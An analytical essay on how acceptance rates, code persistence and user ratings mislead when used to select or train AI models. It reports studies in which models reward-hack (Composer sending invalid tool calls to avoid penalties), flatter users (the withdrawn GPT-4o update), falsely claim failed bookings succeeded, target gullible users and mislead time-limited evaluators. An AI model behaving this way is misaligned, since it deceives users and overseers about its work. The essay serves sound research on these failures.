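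Xia and Miller's study comes closest to testing whether persistence measures quality. They tracked lines added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. Later commits changed or removed agent-written lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, a difference well within the range of chance. By that measure, the two kinds of code were about equally good. But agent-written lines received corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automated scanner also reported 51% more new high-severity security findings per line in agent contributions.

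The bug-fix result depends on which commits are counted as bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated Xia and Miller's design on a different set of 215 projects. They also found no significant difference in overall survival, but whether agent code received more corrective maintenance depended on the method used to classify commits. In their tests, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported very high agreement with one researcher's labels on 100 commits. The scanner findings don't depend on this classification, though scanners raise false alarms.

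How long code appears to survive also depends on how it is measured, so a company's single persistence figure reflects the company's choices about how to count. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses of 854,139 lines, varying choices such as whether to count each line or each change once. Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in many analyses and almost never had a significantly shorter life. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that its code changed sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. Only 3 did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

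### A higher rate from fewer suggestions

Suppose version A of a completion tool shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. Version B uses the same model but hides the suggestions with the lowest confidence scores, so it shows 40, and the programmer accepts 20.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 40 |
| Accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Rejected | 70 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |

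The acceptance rate has risen by two-thirds, but the programmer receives a third less accepted help. The rate rose only because the AI left out suggestions the programmer was likely to reject, not because it wrote better code or persuaded anyone.

Version B may still be the better product, because rejected suggestions interrupt people. If an accepted suggestion is worth 1 and a rejected one is worth −c, version A is worth 30 − 70c and version B is worth 20 − 20c, so B is better when c is more than 0.2. The acceptance rate doesn't measure c, so a company has to find out some other way, for instance by measuring how long tasks take with each version.

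Real releases show the same pattern in milder form. GitHub published test results for three updates to a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Treating the published percentages as relative changes, multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives the change in accepted suggestions:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
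|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The November release had the largest gain in acceptance rate and the only fall in accepted suggestions. GitHub had reasons to accept this tradeoff, since developers had complained of too many suggestions and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. But ranking the releases by acceptance rate would put November first and April last.

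### Training on acceptance at Cursor

In September 2025 Cursor announced a version of Tab, its completion model, that it had trained on users' acceptances and rejections. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

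0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore higher if it makes no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours.

In the example above, the programmer would have accepted 10 of the 60 suggestions that version B hides, or 17%, so hiding them raises the reward from 5 points for version A to 10 for version B. A rejection subtracts a third as many points as an acceptance adds, so anyone who uses this reward is assuming a value for c.

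The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. This is a better result than version B's if the accepted suggestions were as useful as the old ones, but neither percentage measures usefulness.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its agent. In A/B tests, waiting time fell by 10.3%, in addition to the higher persistence and fewer dissatisfied messages already described. The shorter wait may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

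Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a trained system raises its reward in a way its designers did not want. Composer reads files and runs programs by sending commands called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall sharply, and changed the reward.

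Both tricks resemble version B's. Composer avoided being scored on the tasks it expected to do badly.

Cursor defends training on real users by arguing that a model can raise its score on a simulated benchmark by cheating, but a user who needs a job done will notice if it isn't. This argument has some merit. Cursor saw unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks graded by tests, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that public benchmarks match real usefulness only loosely, partly because they specify tasks far more fully than developers do.

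Jackson and colleagues go further and write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it leads to a better model by definition. That conditional is hard to fault, but whether the reward captures what users want is the point in dispute. Users want a payment form that works, while Cursor observes whether they keep the code and what they type next, usually within an hour. These signals match what users want as long as users can tell whether the form works. If Composer has convinced them that a broken form works, the attempted hack doesn't become the "bug report" that Cursor expects.

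The clarifying questions are a difficult case for the defence even though no one was deceived. Users could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, but a quirk in how Cursor turned their reactions into reward let the behaviour spread. Cursor caught it by tracking how often Composer edited code. Its benchmark checks before each release also give some protection against faults that users miss. These are good precautions, but they would be unnecessary if the reward fully captured what users want.

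### How acceptance and persistence fail under pressure

Both measures are open to all four forms of Goodhart's law, through different routes:

| Form | Acceptance rate | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winning version happened to get easy tasks or users who accept readily | The winning version's code happened to land in files that nobody was working on |
| Extremal | Changes become too long to read, so users accept them on trust | Code becomes so hard to understand that people leave it alone |
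| Causal | The developer hides uncertain suggestions, or splits one suggestion into two | The developer steers the AI towards comments and boilerplate, which people rarely touch |
| Adversarial, in the broad sense | Training rewards whatever makes users accept, including misplaced confidence | Training rewards safe, unnecessary edits, or avoiding the difficult ones |

Ziegler and colleagues foresaw that cutting a suggestion in half would probably turn one acceptance into two without helping the user. Optimising for longer contributions has a different problem. An early version of GitHub's newer completion model learned to add too many comments, which GitHub then had to penalise.

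The extremal failure is becoming more likely as programmers delegate more. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, in Cursor data from 2026, the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. When a change is accepted without anyone deciding to accept it, the acceptance reflects very little judgement.

Persistence is less circular than acceptance because outside evidence arrives after the user accepts the code, and more of it arrives over a longer interval. Persistence after six months is therefore a very different measure from persistence after 30 seconds. But the evidence only affects persistence if somebody notices a fault and traces it to the code. A user whom the AI has reassured may never look, and then the code persists for the same reason that the user accepted it. Xia and Miller found a larger maintenance burden from agent-written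 code in projects that merged more changes without review, which suggests that checking matters as well as time.

The AI can also affect persistence directly, by deciding what to change. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most such changes in the projects they studied, but when an agent did change agent-written code, it was almost always the same agent that had written the code. An agent that leaves its own mistakes alone will therefore have a better persistence rate than one that fixes them.

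## Ratings given by the person who was helped

A developer can ask users to rate the help, with a thumbs-up button or a row of stars, instead of inferring their verdict from what they keep. A rating takes one click and works for help that produces no code, such as advice about a quarrel. But users usually give it before they can find out whether the help was any good. People rated those who had influenced them long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have compared some of those ratings with what happened later.

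### Students and patients

Many American universities use students' ratings of professors when deciding whom to promote. It is hard to check whether the ratings reflect good teaching, because students choose their professors and professors mark their own students' work. Carrell and West (2010) avoided both problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the United States Air Force Academy.

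The academy assigned students at random to sections of its introductory calculus course. Every section had the same syllabus and exams, and the professors split the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own students' marks. Students then had to take later courses that built on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor raised their students' marks, both in calculus and in the later courses.

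Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. Professors whom students rated higher for helping them learn tended to have a better effect on calculus marks (rank correlation 0.36) but a worse effect on later marks (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for effect on later marks ranked sixth in the ratings.

The students could tell which professors had prepared them for the upcoming calculus exam, but not which had prepared them for an engineering course a year or more away. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while others taught more broadly. They also suggest that students who did worse than expected in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their professors would deserve less credit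 for the good later results.

These results come from one course at a selective military college, and some of them are fragile. The direct estimate of the relationship between a professor's two effects was negative but not statistically significant. In the 2008 version of the paper, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West called the ratings only "poor predictors" of later achievement. Still, in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found the same negative relationship at Bocconi University in Italy, again with random assignment. They also found that the weather affected the ratings, which fits their theory that students rate how satisfying the experience was.

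The best-known comparison for patients, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012) by Fenton and co-authors, is much harder to interpret. It used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults, which asked, among other things, whether doctors listened carefully and explained things well. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health spending in the following year and a 26% higher risk of death over an average of about four years.

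Fenton and co-authors adjusted for patients' health, insurance and earlier use of care, but nobody had randomly assigned patients to doctors. Someone with a serious illness that the survey didn't fully capture may see a doctor often, come to like that doctor, cost more to treat and die sooner. Cases like this would produce the whole pattern even if satisfying care did no harm, and they could hide a real benefit. The ratings of professors are better evidence that people can give high ratings to help that serves them badly, because random assignment rules out most explanations of this kind.

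### Rated conversations with Claude

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled over 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to learn how users rated conversations that might have left them worse off.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, call a user's partner "toxic" and be believed, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a single transcript rarely shows whether harm followed. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

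Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The ratings compared with the average as follows:

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up |
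|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't really theirs | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

People who have adopted a false belief don't realize it is false. Some of these users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. Someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex-partner is more likely to find out that something went wrong, because the ex-partner may reply angrily or the sender may reread the message and feel that it doesn't sound like them. If they return to the conversation, they can give it a low rating.

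A user's rating can reflect harm only if the user notices the harm, connects it with the AI and still has a chance to rate. Even a programmer who learns a month later that a payment form the AI helped write is broken may blame something else or have no reason to reopen the chat.

However, the contrast in the table is partly a product of the method. Sharma and colleagues identified distorted actions and value judgments partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following an assistant's advice tend to rate it poorly. Those rows leave out users who followed bad advice and never came back to complain. So the data don't establish that people judge actions better than beliefs. They do suggest that people give lower ratings when they have noticed a harm, leaving aside whether later regret is the right standard. The result for value judgments may also rest on few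 conversations, since no case was detected in the sample of 1.5 million.

The higher ratings for risky conversations need some caution too. Relationship advice might simply earn more thumbs-up than coding help, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area. Other explanations are harder to exclude:

- Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it.
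- Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply.
- People choose whether to rate, and Anthropic notes that the sample probably has too many very good and very bad conversations.
- The classifier came within one severity level of human labels over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, especially when the analysis depends on the line between mild and moderate.

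The classifier's input also included what the user wrote. If it counted a user's enthusiastic agreement as a sign of distortion, it would have flagged more conversations with happy users, and that alone would account for some of the extra thumbs-up.

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, also called a *preference model*, instead of using raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model would favour risky replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured risky replies, they would become more common among its picks as the sets grew.

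Risky replies became neither much more nor much less common. This result is less worrying than the thumbs data, perhaps because Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also means the model couldn't be relied on to remove risky replies. The test was rough, since the conversations were artificial and the AI grader sometimes labelled near-identical replies differently.

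### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can include an alternative reply, which the Claude data lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. All three concerned conflicts between people, such as a dispute over household responsibilities.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions either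 as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, repeated | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
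| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. People also wrote a message to the other person. 75% of those who had read the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

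The second experiment repeated the first with new participants, and the results held up, though the same team ran it and used the same replies. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the same reply 0.64 points lower when they thought an AI had written it, but this scepticism didn't significantly change the reply's effect on their judgment of the conflict.

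Participants often called their chatbot objective or fair, and did so at about the same rate whether it was supportive or critical. One reason may be that AI models rarely tell people outright that they are right. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The AI replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission could help raise their ratings, since a user who isn't thinking about the other person won't notice that the advice ignores them.

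AI often takes the user's side in this way. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models released by 2025 on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. The supportive chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

The live chats are the closest match to a user rating their own assistant, but they also make it hardest to tell what good advice would have been. Nobody outside the conversation judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. If so, the supportive chatbot gave them the better advice and deserved the better rating. Forum users did judge the imagined conflicts, but their forum has its own norms. All three experiments measured what people intended to do or wrote to an imagined recipient, not whether they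 repaired a relationship.

The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval because, they say, people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings could therefore come from users marking down a harsh chatbot, and the ratings of two ordinary assistants would probably differ by less than 0.46 points.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues reply to a letter about which people an AI should resemble. They accept that friends, editors and neutral advisers would agree with someone at different rates, so no single human comparison is right for every use. They used the forum's verdict, which comes from people with no stake in the conflict, because many users treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They got similar results with paid online workers as the comparison.

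If a company had run the live experiment to compare two chatbots and recorded only the ratings, the supportive version would have won clearly, with a 95% confidence interval for its lead of 0.27 to 0.66 points. The company would not have learned that this version also made people less willing to apologise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users had liked the update in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version was overly supportive but disingenuous because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, explains how that happened.

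The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a new reward in training, calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

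Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model, which score it on fixed sets of problems and chats, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

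The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also among the measures it uses in such tests. Anything the model had learned to do to win approval in training would probably win approval in the test as well. The offline tests didn't depend on users' reactions, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

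The expert testers also talked to the model, so it could have influenced them too. But they had two advantages over ordinary users. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and they had come to examine it rather than get help with a problem of their own.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

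OpenAI monitored users' feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so users may have helped expose the fault as well as hide it. The company doesn't say what form this feedback took. A written complaint can describe exactly what is wrong with a reply, while an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can hide a serious problem that affects a minority.

The episode is limited evidence about the effects of training on user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no figures and did not compare the model with a version that had every change except the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is clearer evidence about choosing between models, because whatever made this one sycophantic, OpenAI released it after giving users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

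In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later discover that advice was bad, but the Claude users who held on to their false beliefs might have stayed satisfied for a long time. In its second account, OpenAI promised more direct remedies, which were to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release based on testers' judgments even when A/B results looked good.

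### Reporting ratings and choosing by them

Acting on inflated ratings can make them worse, though publishing them doesn't. A buyer who picks the top-rated assistant runs into the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because selecting for high ratings also selects for inflation. A developer runs into the causal form if they tell the assistant to be warm because well-rated conversations are warmer, when the warmth was only a by-product of solving people's problems.

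Those being rated can also act to raise their ratings. Carrell and West point out that professors can do this by inflating grades or cutting difficult material. A company that sells an assistant has similar options if customers compare products by user satisfaction, even if it never trains the assistant on ratings. It can make the assistant more agreeable, or ask for the rating just after a compliment. This is the adversarial form, because the company has a motive to raise the ratings.

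The extremal form is a particular danger when a new model differs a lot from earlier ones. Thumbs-down ratings are good at catching ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer that the user recognises or a reply that ignores the question, but these failures become rarer as models improve. If a new model is also more agreeable than any before it, users may enjoy more of its remaining faults. A developer who trusts ratings because the better model used to get higher ones could then choose the worse model, which may have happened with GPT-4o.

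Choosing between existing models limits how much influence a developer can select at once, but the effect can build up over several releases. Suppose a company makes two candidates for each release, keeps the one with the higher rating and builds the next pair from it. In each pair, quality and influence vary independently with a variance of 1, and there are enough users to average out the noise. The winner will on average score 0.80 points above the pair's expected score, half from quality and half from influence. After five releases, the rating will have risen by an average of 4.0 points, but quality by only 2.0.

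The company in this example never trained on a rating, and its assistant did get better. But half of the improvement it sees comes from influence on users, and that influence carries over into every later version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year and regularly ran A/B tests with users as part of its release process.

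## What happens when assistants are trained on the ratings

Training an assistant on ratings can change it more than using the ratings for selection does. Researchers have studied the effects with simulated users, paid evaluators and the users of a live chatbot.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one.
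2. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

A common type of reward model gives each reply a number. If reply A's number is higher than reply B's by d, the model assumes that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A reply one point ahead should therefore win 73% of comparisons, and a reply two points ahead 88%. Training fits the scores to the choices people made, whatever their reasons. If a confident tone wins as many comparisons as a correct repair, it will add as much to the score. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for drifting far from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes but doesn't correct them.

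Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use a thumbs-up without a second reply for comparison, because it learns from single replies labelled good or bad. In the iterated version, the developer collects ratings of the latest model, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new model. If a reassuring tone gets a few extra thumbs-up in one round, the next round starts with a more reassuring model.

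### Four simulated tasks

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used iterated KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Language models also played the users. Llama itself rated replies from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective in three of the four tasks, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the advice task. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

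| Task | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting what the user wanted to do, such as drink or gamble | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user going ahead, because the simulation then gave them a good experience | Play down the dangers so that more users went ahead |
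| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking task most resembles the earlier payment form example. The assistant sent a command to a booking system and received an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when it reported the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, or kept requesting details as if there had been no error.

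When an assistant falsely reports that it has booked a flight, the user has good reason to be pleased and sincerely gives a high rating. Better judgment wouldn't have changed the rating, because the user didn't know that the flight wasn't booked.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including a model over three times the size of the Llama model.

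### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In those experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which most users rewarded sound advice. The rest, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to advise everyone else properly.

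This can happen without any plan to prey on vulnerable people. Giving everyone good advice loses the approval of the 2%, and giving everyone bad advice loses the approval of the other 98%, but a model that can tell the groups apart can win approval from both by advising them differently. The cue it uses can be unrelated to gullibility. When half the users were susceptible and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to work from the conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

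Averages hide this kind of harm. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, gives harmful replies to 20 of them and treats the rest well. Its average rating goes up because both groups are happy. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies. A standard benchmark could fail to detect the problem at all, because its questions don't include a susceptible user's profile. When Williams and colleagues tested for this, the trained models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores didn't change at all.

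The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best on every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. A likely reason is that slightly more harmful replies kept getting higher ratings than slightly less harmful ones, and the model followed that pattern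 until its replies were more harmful than any example it had seen.

### How much depends on the simulation

No real person rated any of these replies. A small language model simulated the ratings of a gullible smoker, for example, which is weak evidence of how real smokers would rate the advice. The tasks were also artificial, since the booking system always failed and harmful choices led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They also note that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be costly and possibly unethical.

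The advice result depends most on the simulation, and the booking result depends least on it, because the booking result only requires that people prefer good news when they can't see a failure. We can't infer from either result how often a commercial assistant would behave this way. Passengers left without tickets would soon complain to a real airline, but their positive ratings would already be in the training data.

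Meta has come closer to a real test. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so about once per thousand replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model with separate rewards for safety and for helpfulness as judged by expert annotators. Two versions also received a reward for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

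| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes several times in a row.

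This reward hack is easy to spot, but the fall in helpfulness is less obvious and probably matters more. Users gave more hearts to a model that scored worse on a helpfulness measure based on annotators' judgments. The annotators aren't necessarily right, since the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be just what people want. But the reward model for hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Its scores still correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier models, so a developer who checked only whether it predicted users' reactions would have thought it excellent.

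Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which gained some hearts with a small loss of helpfulness. Their experiment shows that training on users' reactions can change a real product in unwanted ways, but they found nothing like the lies in the booking task.

### Evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also teaches models to mislead annotators, who might seem a safer source of ratings because they take no part in the user's task. The study compared models before and after training on two tasks with known answers.

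In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Most of the 35 reading evaluators were teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. All earned more for correct judgments.

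Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one built for that task and the other built from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. The third, for the programming task, rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose it because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

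| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models weren't much better at either task, but people were much more likely to approve their mistakes. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators were affected. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the model's training.

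The trained reading models produced more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. This made faults harder to find by reading, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but was easier to recognise as wrong.

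### Missing stories

The main criticism of this study comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the experiment made it almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly. Carroll also co-authored the study with simulated users.

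Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each story to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the assistant usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story, so it couldn't check the answer and had little to reward except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

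They then fixed the reading task with the general reward. They gave both the assistant and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could handle its length, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

This is strong evidence that the original setup was fragile, but it doesn't show that the missing stories caused all of the reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return, so the model or the prompts must have mattered too. They also defined reward hacking narrowly, as rising reward with falling accuracy. A model that stayed at chance while becoming more persuasive wouldn't count, though it could still mislead people.

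They repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which could have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain that model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the effect.

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that they never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit is different from intending to make it deceive. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, even if the leading laboratories can afford to avoid it.

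Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned these choices. They also point out that judges in the earlier research that inspired the setup had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. This objection seems fair, because the reward model couldn't look up any quotations, while a person with three minutes can look up at least one.

### What survives the dispute

The evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody has shown a fault in that measurement. The dispute is over whether ordinary training would have produced those models. The original experiment can't settle that for the reading task. The evidence from the programming task is stronger, though it comes from one small model and ten evaluators.

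The earlier model of an assistant that divides its effort between quality and influence helps explain why the stories mattered. Suppose the judge detects only a fraction, w, of any improvement in quality. The score is then

S = wax + by

and the assistant's best choice raises quality by

wa² / √(w²a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 2, quality rises by 0.45 when the judge detects all of the improvement (w = 1), by 0.12 when the judge detects a quarter of it (w = 0.25), and not at all when w is zero. In the original reading task, w was close to zero because the reward model had no story to check answers against, and a was low because the assistant didn't have the full story. Restoring the story raised both a and w, so the assistant could then earn more reward by learning to give correct answers.

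How large the problem is in practice depends on how often real judges are this poorly informed. Users who can't see that a booking failed and programmers who approve changes too long to read are in much the same position as the reward model without a story.

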